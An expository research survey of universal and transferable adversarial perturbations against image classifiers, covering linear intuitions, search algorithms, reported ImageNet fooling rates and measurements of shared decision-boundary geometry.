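# Universal and transferable adversarial perturbations

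## Definitions and a linear example

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained classifier give a different, usually wrong, answer. Most are found by searching for a change that fools one particular model on one particular image. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that alters a model's output on most inputs, and a transferable perturbation also fools models that weren't used to create it. Researchers reported both in ordinary image classifiers between 2013 and 2016, but they still disagree about whether a search exposes weaknesses shared by many inputs and models or mostly finds accidental quirks of a single image and network.

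### Images as vectors

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, with one number per pixel for greyscale images and three for colour. MNIST, a small benchmark used in much of the early work, consists of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 grey pixels, so each digit is a point in a 784-dimensional space. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) write the classifier as a function from such vectors to a finite set of labels. The model typically computes a score for each class and outputs the label with the highest score.

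The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) describes the boundary's local shape using the shortest vector that moves an image onto it. The vector's length is the image's distance from an error, and its direction is normal to the boundary because the shortest path to a smooth surface meets it at a right angle.

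Two measures of a perturbation's size are common. The l2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. A norm budget is a limit on one of these norms. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) allowed changes that people can barely see in photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The limit was either an l-infinity norm of 10, on a pixel scale that runs to 255, or an l2 norm of 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for the average photograph.

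Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the model's error grows as each pixel changes. The one-step attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) raises or lowers every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, whichever increases the loss. The attack in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) takes many small steps instead, and clips each pixel's total change to that maximum after each step.

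The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. It ignores the true label, so a change from a wrong label to the correct one still counts.

When two models are involved, an attacker builds the perturbation against the source model and then tries it on the target model. This setup predates the work on deep networks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) considered an attacker who cannot inspect a malware detector. The attacker collects separate data of the same kind, trains a substitute model on it and follows the substitute's gradient.

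The transfer rate is the share of perturbations successful on the source model that also succeed on the target. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts only images that both models classify correctly before the change. Without this filter, errors the target already makes can easily be mistaken for transfer. Szegedy and colleagues counted all of the target's errors. One of their targets, a linear classifier with deliberately extreme regularization, misclassified 21.2% of its training digits without any perturbation. Perturbations built against a second linear classifier raised the error rate to 22.7%, as did random noise about five times as large.

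### Across inputs and across models

Universality and transfer are easy to confuse, but a perturbation can have either property without the other. An experimenter tests universality by adding the same vector to new images while keeping the model fixed, and tests transfer by giving the same perturbed image to a different model. A vector might make one network misclassify nearly every photograph but have no effect on another network, or a perturbation might fool ten networks on one photograph but none of them on any other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made this distinction in their 2016 paper and called a vector that generalizes in both ways "doubly universal".

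Researchers found transferable perturbations before universal ones. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks on one half and a third on the other, and searched for the smallest perturbation that made each network fail on each test digit. On networks trained on the other half, these perturbations produced error rates of 5% to 8%. Noise of similar size produced 2% to 3%, about the same as the error rates on clean digits, so the perturbations did transfer, but weakly. When they increased the typical pixel change from 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rates across the two halves rose to between 22% and 50%, while the error rates for noise of the new size stayed below 3%.

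Separately trained models often give the same perturbed image the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as a problem for existing explanations, which blamed overfitting or the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, because separately trained models should overfit in different places. They proposed in 2014 that networks behave too much like linear classifiers, and that linear classifiers trained on the same task end up with similar weights.

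"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test in which two simpler models classified perturbed digits that had fooled a deep network. When a shallow linear model also erred, it chose the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. When a radial basis function network erred, it chose that label 54.3% of the time. This second model is much less linear and is confident only near learned centres. The result is consistent with the proposal that linear behaviour causes models to share mistakes, though the paper acknowledges that this doesn't explain all of them.

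### Ten thousand small changes

A linear classifier might have 10,000 inputs, the pixels of a 100-by-100 greyscale image, each with a weight of +1 or −1. To compute a score, it multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. It labels the image "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

Lowering every input with weight +1 by 0.01 and raising every input with weight −1 by 0.01 reduces the score by 0.01 per input, or 100 over all 10,000 inputs. If the sign of each change is instead chosen by a coin flip, the changes mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. Both perturbations change each input by 0.01 and have an l2 length of 1, so they are the same size under either norm, but the first moves the score about a hundred times as far as the random one typically does.

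In the general formula from Goodfellow and colleagues, an aligned perturbation changes the score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs, m is the average magnitude of the weights and ε is the budget per input. The effect therefore grows with n even when the budget per input stays fixed. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that to change a linear classifier's answer, a random perturbation typically has to be about √n times as long as the shortest one that works. In this example, that factor is 100. A classifier can therefore tolerate a lot of camera noise and still fail under an aligned perturbation too faint to notice.

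Suppose a second classifier is trained for the same task. Its weights are also +1 or −1, and they match the first classifier's on 6,000 inputs and differ on 4,000. The cosine between the two weight vectors, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, is (6,000 − 4,000) / 10,000, or 0.2. The perturbation built against the first classifier lowers the second one's score by 0.01 × 2,000, or 20, so an image that scores 15 on both classifiers changes class on both.

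| Change to each input | Score on the first classifier | Score on the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 |
| 0.01, random signs | about 14 to 16 | about 14 to 16 |
| 0.0016, against the first classifier's weights | −1 | 11.8 |
| 0.01, against the first classifier's weights | −85 | −5 |

Agreement on 60% of the weights is far above chance, since two sets of coin flips of this length would agree on 50%, give or take half a percentage point. An attack on one model can damage another that is only modestly similar, provided that the attack is larger than it needs to be to fool the first.

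Without the overshoot, a perturbation just large enough to fool the first classifier lowers the second classifier's output only from 15 to 11.8, as the third row of the table shows. Szegedy and colleagues also found that minimal perturbations transferred poorly between real networks and that enlarged ones transferred much better. Accordingly, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, study attacks that use the whole perturbation budget to make the source model as confidently wrong as possible.

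In the same paper, Demontis and colleagues generalize the 0.2 from the example. They define transferability as the target model's loss on the perturbed input, and approximate that loss linearly. Under an l2 budget, the increase in loss from a transferred perturbation, divided by the increase from one built directly against the target, then equals the cosine between the two models' gradients. In the example, this ratio is 20/100, or 0.2. They also name two influences that the example holds fixed: the size of the target's gradient, and how much the source model's loss would change if the model had been trained on a different sample of data.

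If shared linear structure drives transfer, perturbations should transfer most between linear models. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five models of each of several types on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST digits. Logistic regressions are linear except for a final squashing of the score, and perturbations transferred between them at rates above 94%. The lowest rate between neural networks was 49%. The perturbation budget was large, at 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so the comparison between model types is more informative than the rates themselves.

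A single perturbation can also fool a linear classifier on many images, because the classifier's gradient is its weight vector, which is the same at every input. In the example, adding the fixed vector lowers every score by 100, which pushes cats with scores below 100 across the boundary but moves dogs further from it. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the fooling rate therefore cannot exceed one half.

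For this reason, the 2017 analysis by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues speaks of a universal direction for linear classifiers, where the vector fools one class and its negative fools the other. With more classes, a fixed vector can fool a larger share of images. It adds a constant to each class's score, and a large enough vector can send every image to a single label, which would change 99.9% of the predictions if there were 1,000 equally common labels. Whether a vector within a small norm limit can come close to that rate has to be tested experimentally.

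The arithmetic applies only partly to neural networks, which are not linear. Taken literally, the 2014 account requires the network to act as one linear function all the way from the image to its perturbed copy. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this. The networks tested were less linear along the one-step attack's direction than along random directions.

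That is evidence against the straight-line picture, but less so against the narrower claim that transfer depends on how well two models' gradients line up. *S$^4$ST* (2024) still treats gradient alignment as a direct measure of transfer. It also reports that plain repeated steps towards a chosen wrong label quickly reduce the source model's alignment with the target models, so taking more steps can reduce transfer. This cannot happen in the linear example, because the gradient there never changes.

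### Three tests of a systematic weakness

A systematic weakness is an error that recurs across inputs, separately trained models or repeated searches. An idiosyncratic weakness is specific to one input, one trained model or one run of the search. The linear classifier's weakness is systematic in all three senses, but for a network each sense needs its own test.

A perturbation fitted to a few hundred images may work only on those images, so the fooling rate that matters is the one measured on images not used in the search. That rate also needs to be compared with the fooling rate of a random vector of the same length.

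Transferability is tested on separately trained models, and the test is harder when the models have less in common. It is lenient when two networks share a design and training images and differ only in their random starting weights. Szegedy's test, which trains models on separate halves of MNIST, is harder, although both halves come from a single collection of digits. A perturbation can fail to transfer even between models that are accurate and easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues imagine two models trained on separate subsets of the input features, where an attack aimed at one would not fool the other. In the linear example, the first classifier would use only the first 5,000 inputs and the second only the rest. The cosine between their weight vectors would be 0, so a perturbation built for one would not shift the other's score.

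Any competent search against the linear classifier with an l-infinity budget returns the same vector or its negative. In 2016 experiments, however, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their search five times on one network, with the images in a different order each time, and obtained five different vectors. No two had a cosine similarity above 0.1.

The vectors fail this test when compared individually. They could still pass a looser test, which asks only that they lie in a shared subspace, a small set of directions that holds much of the vulnerability. A subspace of 400 dimensions is small compared with the roughly 150,000 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, yet two random vectors from it have a typical cosine of only about 0.05. Low cosines therefore don't settle whether the vectors share a subspace.

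The distinction matters whenever a search maximizes a trained model's score, because the search can succeed as easily by finding an error in the score as by finding a better input. Biggio and colleagues had already warned that following a learned score can lead into regions where the training data barely constrain it. A second, separately trained model will often reveal idiosyncratic errors by giving a different score, but it is likely to share systematic errors, in which case a new search may well end in the same place.

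## Experiments that build one perturbation for many images

One fixed vector can fool a linear classifier on many images because the classifier's gradient is the same everywhere. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, so it wasn't obvious that any such vector existed for deep networks. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for a vector v whose norm is at most a budget ξ and which changes the network's predicted label on at least a fraction 1 − δ of natural images. This fraction is the target fooling rate, so if δ = 0.2, v must fool the network on at least four out of five images.

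### The algorithm

The search starts from v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images one at a time:

1. Add the current v to the image. If the network's label has already changed, go on to the next image.
2. If it hasn't, find the shortest extra push that takes the perturbed image over the decision boundary.
3. Add that push to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest vector that doesn't. Under an l-infinity budget this means clipping each number to the limit, and under an l2 budget it means shrinking the whole vector.

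After each full pass, the algorithm measures the fooling rate on the sample and stops if the rate has reached the target. Otherwise, it makes another pass. Solving step 2 exactly is impractical for a deep network, so the search uses DeepFool, an earlier approximate method that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards it.

To illustrate the steps, suppose each image has two pixels, so a perturbation is a pair (a, b), and the budget limits the change in each pixel to at most 3. Three images lie in different parts of the plane, each near a straight stretch of the decision boundary. The first image changes label once b reaches 2, the second once a + b reaches 6, and the third once a reaches 3.

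| Image | Shortest extra push | Perturbation afterwards | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (0, 0) | none |
| First | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | first |
| Second | (2, 2) | (2, 3), clipped from (2, 4) | first |
| Third | (1, 0) | (3, 3) | all three |

The push for the second image exceeded the budget, and clipping left that image short of its boundary. The push for the third image then moved both images across their boundaries, because increasing *a* moves both towards an error.

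If the third image's boundary lay at a = −3 instead, no vector within the budget could fool all three images. Fooling the third would limit a + b to at most 0, while fooling the second requires a sum of 6. The search would stop at (−3, 3) after one pass if the target were two thirds, but it would never stop if the target were 100%. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, point out that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge.

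### Results on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the search on six ImageNet classifiers, using a sample of 10,000 training images (ten per class), and tested the resulting perturbations on 50,000 validation images. When each pixel value could change by up to 10, the fooling rates ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. When the perturbation's l2 norm could be up to 2,000, they ranged from 82.0% for GoogLeNet to 90.3% for VGG-16. The rates on the sample were at most 2.4 percentage points higher than on the validation images, so the search had hardly overfitted.

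The method also worked with far fewer images, though less well. A perturbation built from only 500 images fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images, even though at least half of the 1,000 classes had no examples in the sample.

On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation of norm 2,000 had a fooling rate of about 85%, compared with 10% for random vectors of the same norm. Three other kinds of vector also did much worse at comparable norms: a perturbation built for one image, the average image, and the sum of the perturbations built separately for every sample image. The sum is a useful control because the algorithm also adds up perturbations for individual images, but it computes each one starting from the current v and skips images on which v already fools the network.

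Later runs haven't always matched the original figures. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report 75.4% for the same algorithm on VGG-16, close to the original 78.3%, but only 55.0% on GoogLeNet, against the original 78.9%. With 500 images, their GoogLeNet figure is 15.9%. Differences in implementation or in the networks' trained weights might explain the mismatch with the original results. Since newer methods exceed even the original rates, the mismatch casts doubt more on the algorithm's reliability than on the existence of universal perturbations.

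The fooling rate ignores true labels, so it also counts label changes on images that the network already misclassified. In the tests by Shafahi and colleagues, VGG-16 misclassified 29.1% of the validation images without any perturbation. If a perturbation changed the labels of all those images, a fooling rate of 78.3% would mean that 49.2% of images had gone from right to wrong.

For this reason Shafahi and colleagues reran the original algorithm and measured accuracy instead. With 5,000 sample images and ten passes, the resulting perturbation reduced VGG-16's validation accuracy from 70.9% to 36.0% and GoogLeNet's from 69.7% to 40.7%. These drops are large, though smaller than the reported fooling rates suggest.

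### Dominant labels

Most fooled images receive one of a few labels. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received under the perturbation. The graph split into separate clusters, and within each cluster most of the arrows pointed to a single label. The researchers did not choose these dominant labels, because the algorithm accepts any change of label.

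Linear classifiers with many classes have the same tendency, because adding a large enough fixed vector to any image produces the same label. For deep networks, the 2016 paper hypothesizes that the dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, so they are easy to reach from many images.

An average fooling rate can hide large differences between classes. For instance, images that already carry a dominant label may well keep it. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) cites later work which found that universal perturbations don't affect all classes equally.

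### Other objectives

Shafahi and colleagues replaced the sequence of boundary crossings with ordinary gradient ascent. Their objective is the network's average loss on the perturbed sample,

(1/N) Σ loss(xᵢ + v),

which they maximize subject to the norm budget. Each step takes a batch of images, moves v in the direction that raises their average loss, and projects v back into the budget.

The usual classification loss in this objective has no upper limit, so a vector could achieve a high average loss by making the network extremely confident in a wrong answer on one image. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss, so the vector must raise the loss on more images to increase the average further. On Inception-V3, the capped version produced a stronger attack. With the same 5,000 images and ten passes as in their rerun of the original algorithm, gradient ascent reduced VGG-16's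 accuracy to 22.5% in 953 seconds, while the rerun took 6,076 seconds.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, compute a perturbation from the Jacobian of one internal layer, without using labels or a loss. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each of the layer's outputs changes with each pixel. Multiplying it by a small perturbation approximates how far the layer's output moves. They stack the Jacobians of a batch of images and look for the vector within the budget that moves the outputs most in total. If lengths are l2 norms, this is the leading singular vector, the direction that the stacked matrix stretches most. For one layer of VGG-19 the matrix would fill about 30 terabytes, so they find the vector by repeated multiplication without writing out the matrix.

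With 64 images, the best of these vectors had a fooling rate of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. With 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was 56%. These are the best results among several layers, and other layers of VGG-19 gave between 33% and 52%. Disturbing an early layer is evidently an effective way to change labels, but the size of the disturbance, as measured by the singular value, doesn't reliably predict how many will change. The VGG-19 layer that gave 60% had the smallest singular value of the four reported, about 785, while the layer with the largest, about 3,064, gave 52%.

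Data-free methods use no sample images. The earliest in the 2021 survey, Fast Feature Fool, looks for a perturbation that increases the activations at every layer. It had fooling rates of 47.1% on VGG-16 and 43.6% on VGG-19.

Yan and Tian (2025) build v from the network's weights in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*. They argue that the nonlinear parts of common image networks, such as max-pooling, never enlarge the difference between two inputs, so any amplification must come from the linear layers. Their method computes the direction that each linear layer stretches most, then adjusts v so that the disturbance reaching each layer aligns with that direction. The rates were 93.4% on VGG-16 and 92.3% on VGG-19, but only 60.4% on GoogLeNet and 65.5% on ResNet-152.

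The theorem behind the method shows that the whole network can amplify a difference by at most the product of the most each linear layer can amplify one separately. It doesn't show that a real network comes close to that bound. The paper reports that the success rate falls by only 4% when the attacker can see just half of the linear layers, which holds for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but on VGG-16 the rate falls from 93.4% to 67.1%.

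Even so, only the data-free experiments rule out the possibility that the perturbation exploits peculiarities of the sample images, because they compute it from the network's weights alone. Its effect on thousands of photographs must therefore come from something the network does to many inputs.

### Generator networks

A fourth group of methods trains a second network, a generator, to turn random noise into a universal perturbation. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) presented an early version. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017), the generator receives a fixed noise pattern, and a scaling step keeps its output within the budget. Training adjusts the generator's weights to increase the target classifier's error on photographs with that output added, while the classifier's weights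 stay fixed. At an l2 norm of 2,000, the fooling rate was 93.9% on VGG-16, compared with 90.3% for the original algorithm, but 79.5% on ResNet-152, compared with 88.5%.

The l2 perturbation for VGG-16 contained a visible bird-like shape in one corner. When Poursaeed and colleagues instead trained generators to push every image towards one chosen label, the perturbations contained patterns resembling that class. This suggests that some labels may dominate because the perturbation itself contains enough evidence for a class to outweigh the photograph. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation in their survey, citing an analysis in which the network's output on a perturbed image correlated more with its response to the perturbation than with its response to the photograph. Perturbations built for single images did not dominate the output in this way.

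*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trains one generator to produce many perturbations. The training objective has two terms. One lowers the classifier's confidence in its original label, and the other rewards the generator when two of its perturbations, added to the same image, lead to different classifier outputs. The trained generator turns any ten random numbers into a perturbation. Over 100 such perturbations, the average fooling rate was 90.4% on GoogLeNet, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and 77.6% on VGG-16, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A single classifier therefore has many universal perturbations that are nearly equally effective.

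In the same paper, Mopuri and colleagues state that repeated runs of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm produce very similar perturbations, even with a different starting point or image order. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found instead that five searches of one network gave nearly perpendicular vectors.

The two claims may be partly compatible, because the 2016 paper also reports that its five vectors have similar visual patterns. Two copies of one fine texture, shifted by a few pixels, can look alike and still have a cosine similarity near zero. If that happened here, the searches found different vectors that exploit the same kind of weakness.

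### Results from 2025 and 2026

DM-UAP, a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, deliberately makes the search for v harder. Before each update of v, it takes a batch of images and slightly alters a copy of the network to lower its loss on them. It then alters the images, also within a limit, to lower the loss further. Finally, it changes v to raise the altered network's loss on the altered images. The permitted alterations grow over 20 passes through the data. A vector that depends on the network's exact weights or the sample's exact pixels should lose its effect under these alterations.

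The table gives fooling rates on the network used in the search, with changes of up to 10 per pixel value.

| Method | Sample images | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 10,000 | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| Mopuri and colleagues | 10,000 | 90.4% | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
| Yan and Tian | none | 60.4% | 93.4% | 92.3% | 65.5% |
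| Zhang and colleagues, DM-UAP | 500 | 88.1% | 96.8% | 96.6% | 83.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, DM-UAP | 10,000 | 93.3% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 92.9% |

In the same comparison, plain gradient ascent with 500 images had a fooling rate of 18.9% on ResNet-152, against 83.9% for DM-UAP. The weak results from small samples in earlier work were therefore due to the search methods, since 500 images contain enough information to find an effective universal perturbation. DM-UAP takes longer, about two hours and 20 minutes on VGG-16 compared with 28 minutes for gradient ascent.

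In *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a mathematical bound on the gap between a perturbation's success on sample images and its success on new ones. By "transferability" they mainly mean success on new images. The bound depends on the search's stability, which measures how much the final vector changes when a different image replaces one of the samples. If the vector barely changes, it can't depend much on any one image.

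Jin and colleagues also identify a problem with clipping. A perturbed pixel must stay in the valid range, so black pixels can't get darker or white ones brighter. They prove that if a search clips v itself to suit each image in turn and converges, v must satisfy the limits of every image at once. If one sample image is black at a given pixel and another is white there, v must be zero at that pixel.

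To address this, they clip v to the average of these limits and add random noise to each gradient step. They prove that, for this version, an upper bound on the gap first falls exponentially and then rises towards a constant. The bound limits the difference in loss between old and new images, so it doesn't guarantee a high fooling rate on either. The clipping theorem also doesn't cover methods such as Poursaeed and colleagues', which clip the perturbed photograph instead of v.

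Evolutionary search can build a universal perturbation without gradients. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) keep a population of up to 50 candidate perturbations, recombine and randomly mutate them, and favour those that cause many errors without exceeding a shrinking size limit. After 64 generations on GoogLeNet, the resulting perturbation reduced the network's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%.

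The size of this perturbation isn't directly comparable with the usual budgets. Wang and colleagues report a mean squared change below 50, which on a 224 by 224 colour image allows an l2 norm of up to about 2,700. It's also unclear how much of the misclassification required a search. In the paper's illustrated run, the random first generation already had a misclassification score of 51.6%, and 64 generations raised it only to 54.7% while reducing the norm from about 110 to 40 in the units of the search. The paper compares its result with an earlier evolutionary method, but a comparison with random noise of the final size would be more informative.

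The same perturbation reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from 81.1% to 58.2%. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate them through attention instead of convolution. The perturbation reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network like GoogLeNet, by 45.2 percentage points, about twice as much. This fits the remark in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have limitations on transformers.

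In the other direction, a DM-UAP vector built on the transformer ViT-B fooled five convolutional networks at rates from 38.3% on ResNet-152 to 62.4% on GoogLeNet. Universal perturbations are therefore not limited to convolutional networks. But both results come from testing a perturbation on a different model from the one used to build it, so they reflect transfer between models as well as universality across images.

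### What averaging over images selects

Most of these methods score a candidate vector by its total or average effect on a sample of images, so they favour weaknesses that the images share. If every photograph had a thousand weaknesses of its own and one in common with all the others, such a search would return the common one, and its high fooling rate would not be evidence about the other thousand. The cap on each image's loss strengthens this preference, because it is meant to stop one very vulnerable image from dominating the score.

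However, averaging cannot create a shared weakness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that if the decision boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would be about as long as a random one that fools the classifier. They estimate that length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet photographs, ten times the length they allowed. The boundaries must therefore be partly aligned, and the team went on to measure this alignment directly.

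The same estimate also shows that a universal perturbation is much longer than the smallest perturbation that causes an error on a single image. By the √n rule for random perturbations, with √n about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image, the nearest error is only about 50 away. A universal perturbation of norm 2,000 is roughly 40 times as long. Universal attacks also use larger per-pixel budgets. Shafahi and colleagues note that changes of 2 are often enough to do considerable damage when an attacker builds a separate perturbation for each image, whereas universal attacks usually use 10.

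A much smaller perturbation than the universal one is thus enough to make the model misclassify a typical photograph. These smaller perturbations might point in similar directions across photographs or be specific to each one, and a high fooling rate is compatible with both.

The fooling rate doesn't show why one perturbation works on so many images. Aligned decision boundaries, large regions for a few labels, and perturbations that resemble a class would each let one vector fool most images, and all three could describe the same fact. The data-free methods narrow the possibilities a little, because they find universal perturbations without averaging over photographs. But the fooling rate of Yan and Tian's method ranges from 60% on GoogLeNet to 94% on AlexNet, so whatever it exploits is stronger in some networks than in others.

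## Measurements of the directions in which networks are vulnerable

Researchers have looked for similarities between the decision boundaries near different photographs, mainly in which way the boundaries face and how they curve.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest way to look at a network's decision boundary, which is to cut image space with a plane through one image and mark the label that the network gives at each point. Some planes show a strongly curved boundary close to the image, and others show a flat one. If the plane runs along two random directions, the boundary is usually far away. Each plane covers only two directions out of about 150,000 for a colour photograph, so it can't show which vulnerable directions many images share.

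### Boundary normals from many images

In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared CaffeNet's decision boundaries near many images. For each validation image they found the shortest vector that changed the network's label, which is normal to the boundary. They scaled these vectors to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular values. The first singular value measures how much of the columns' combined length lies along the single direction that captures the most of it. The second measures how much of the remainder lies along the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on.

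If 100 unit normals all lie along one line, as they do for a linear classifier with two classes, the first singular value is 10 and the rest are 0. If they are all perpendicular to each other, every singular value is 1. If half of each normal's squared length lies along a direction common to all the images, and the other half along a direction that belongs to that image alone, the first singular value is about 7.1 and the other 99 are about 0.7. So a fast decay means that a few directions account for much of the normals, but each normal can still have a component specific to its image.

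The singular values for CaffeNet decayed quickly compared with those for random unit vectors. To test whether the leading directions matter for errors, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the top 100 singular vectors. It fooled nearly 38% of a separate set of images, compared with 10% for a random vector not restricted to that subspace and 85% for the vector found by their search algorithm.

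A rough calculation shows why the restriction helps. A random vector of norm 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace has a typical component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along any given direction in that subspace, compared with only about 5 in the full image space. For most photographs, the nearest boundary is about 50 away, by the estimate in the previous section. If the boundaries were flat and their normals lay wholly inside the subspace, the vector's component toward the boundary would exceed 50 for about 40% of images. The close match with 38% is partly luck, because real normals lie only partly in the subspace and images differ in their distance from the boundary.

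The same calculation implies that a random vector's fooling rate can't exceed one half, as for the linear classifier, because the vector points away from a flat boundary as often as towards it. The singular values don't reflect this limit, since a normal and its negative lie along the same line. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap between 38% and 85% to their algorithm, which chooses a direction in the subspace to maximize the fooling rate instead of drawing one at random.

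Stacking also works outside image classification. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies it to networks that recover a transmitted message from a noisy signal. The method multiplies each sample's gradient by its transpose, averages these matrices, and computes one universal perturbation from the average. The eigenvectors of that average are the singular vectors of the stacked gradients.

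### Curvature shared between images

Curved boundaries can remove the ceiling of one half. An image 1 unit inside a circular boundary of radius 5 reaches the boundary if it moves 3 units in either direction at right angles to the shortest route out. If the boundary were a straight line, no such sideways movement would reach it. A direction along which the boundary bends towards many images could therefore fool most of them with either sign. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved in 2017 that shared curvature of this kind is enough for small universal perturbations to exist.

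In the same paper they looked for such directions in LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The measurement has four steps:

1. For each of 100 training images, find the nearest point on the decision boundary.
2. At that point, compute the matrix of second derivatives of the difference between the two classes' scores, and keep only the part that describes movement along the boundary.
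3. Average the 100 matrices.
4. Take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions with the most curvature towards the images on average.

If the boundaries curve towards one image and away from another along the same direction, the two contributions cancel in step 3, leaving only the directions in which many boundaries curve the same way.

The researchers then drew random vectors from this subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the norm that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. The vectors fooled it on nearly 85% of validation images. The 2016 search algorithm achieved a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 images to do so, while the curvature method used 100. Random vectors of the same norm from a subspace of boundary normals did clearly worse, so on LeNet the alignment of the normals can't fully explain the network's vulnerability.

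The search algorithm doesn't measure curvature. But when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted cross-sections of the decision boundary for LeNet and CaffeNet, the boundary curved strongly towards the images along the algorithm's vectors and was nearly flat along random directions. This makes it more likely that ordinary universal attacks exploit shared curvature, and that it isn't just a second way to build them.

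Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) point out in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that the term "curvature" needs some care here. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their boundaries consist of flat pieces, and the curvature at any point is either zero or undefined. The experiments measure how much the gradient changes over a small finite step, which describes a smoothed version of the boundary.

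Different networks also seem to share some of their curved directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used principal angles to compare LeNet's subspace with that of Network in Network (NiN), another convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already matched. An angle of zero means the subspaces share a direction. The first angles between LeNet and NiN were very small, much smaller than those between two random subspaces.

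On ImageNet, they took a fixed direction from CaffeNet's subspace and plotted cross-sections of VGG-16's boundary along it. Most of these also curved towards the image. This evidence is weaker because it consists of a handful of pictures, but it comes from a much deeper network than CaffeNet.

### Why repeated searches find different vectors

The five GoogLeNet vectors from 2016 could lie in a small shared subspace even though their cosines are at most 0.1, since two random vectors in a 100-dimensional space also typically have a cosine of 0.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues demonstrated in 2017 that vectors from a shared subspace can be nearly orthogonal. They drew several vectors from the curvature subspace of a CIFAR-10 network, and the cosine between two of them was below 0.1, although vectors drawn this way fooled the network on most images.

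The evidence that the GoogLeNet vectors share a subspace comes from the fooling rates of 38% and 85% and from the cross-sections. The cosines are consistent with a shared subspace but don't prove there is one, since random vectors in the full image space typically have a cosine of only about 0.003. The cosines also don't determine the subspace's size. Five vectors make ten pairs, and if the vectors were drawn at random from 100 dimensions, one or two pairs would probably have a cosine above 0.1. A few hundred dimensions would fit slightly better.

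### Many directions around a single image

Finding many directions that lead to an error from a single image is not evidence that different images share those directions. Each image could have dozens of its own, with no overlap between images, and then no universal perturbation would exist. The literature uses "adversarial subspace" both for the directions around a single image and for those shared across images.

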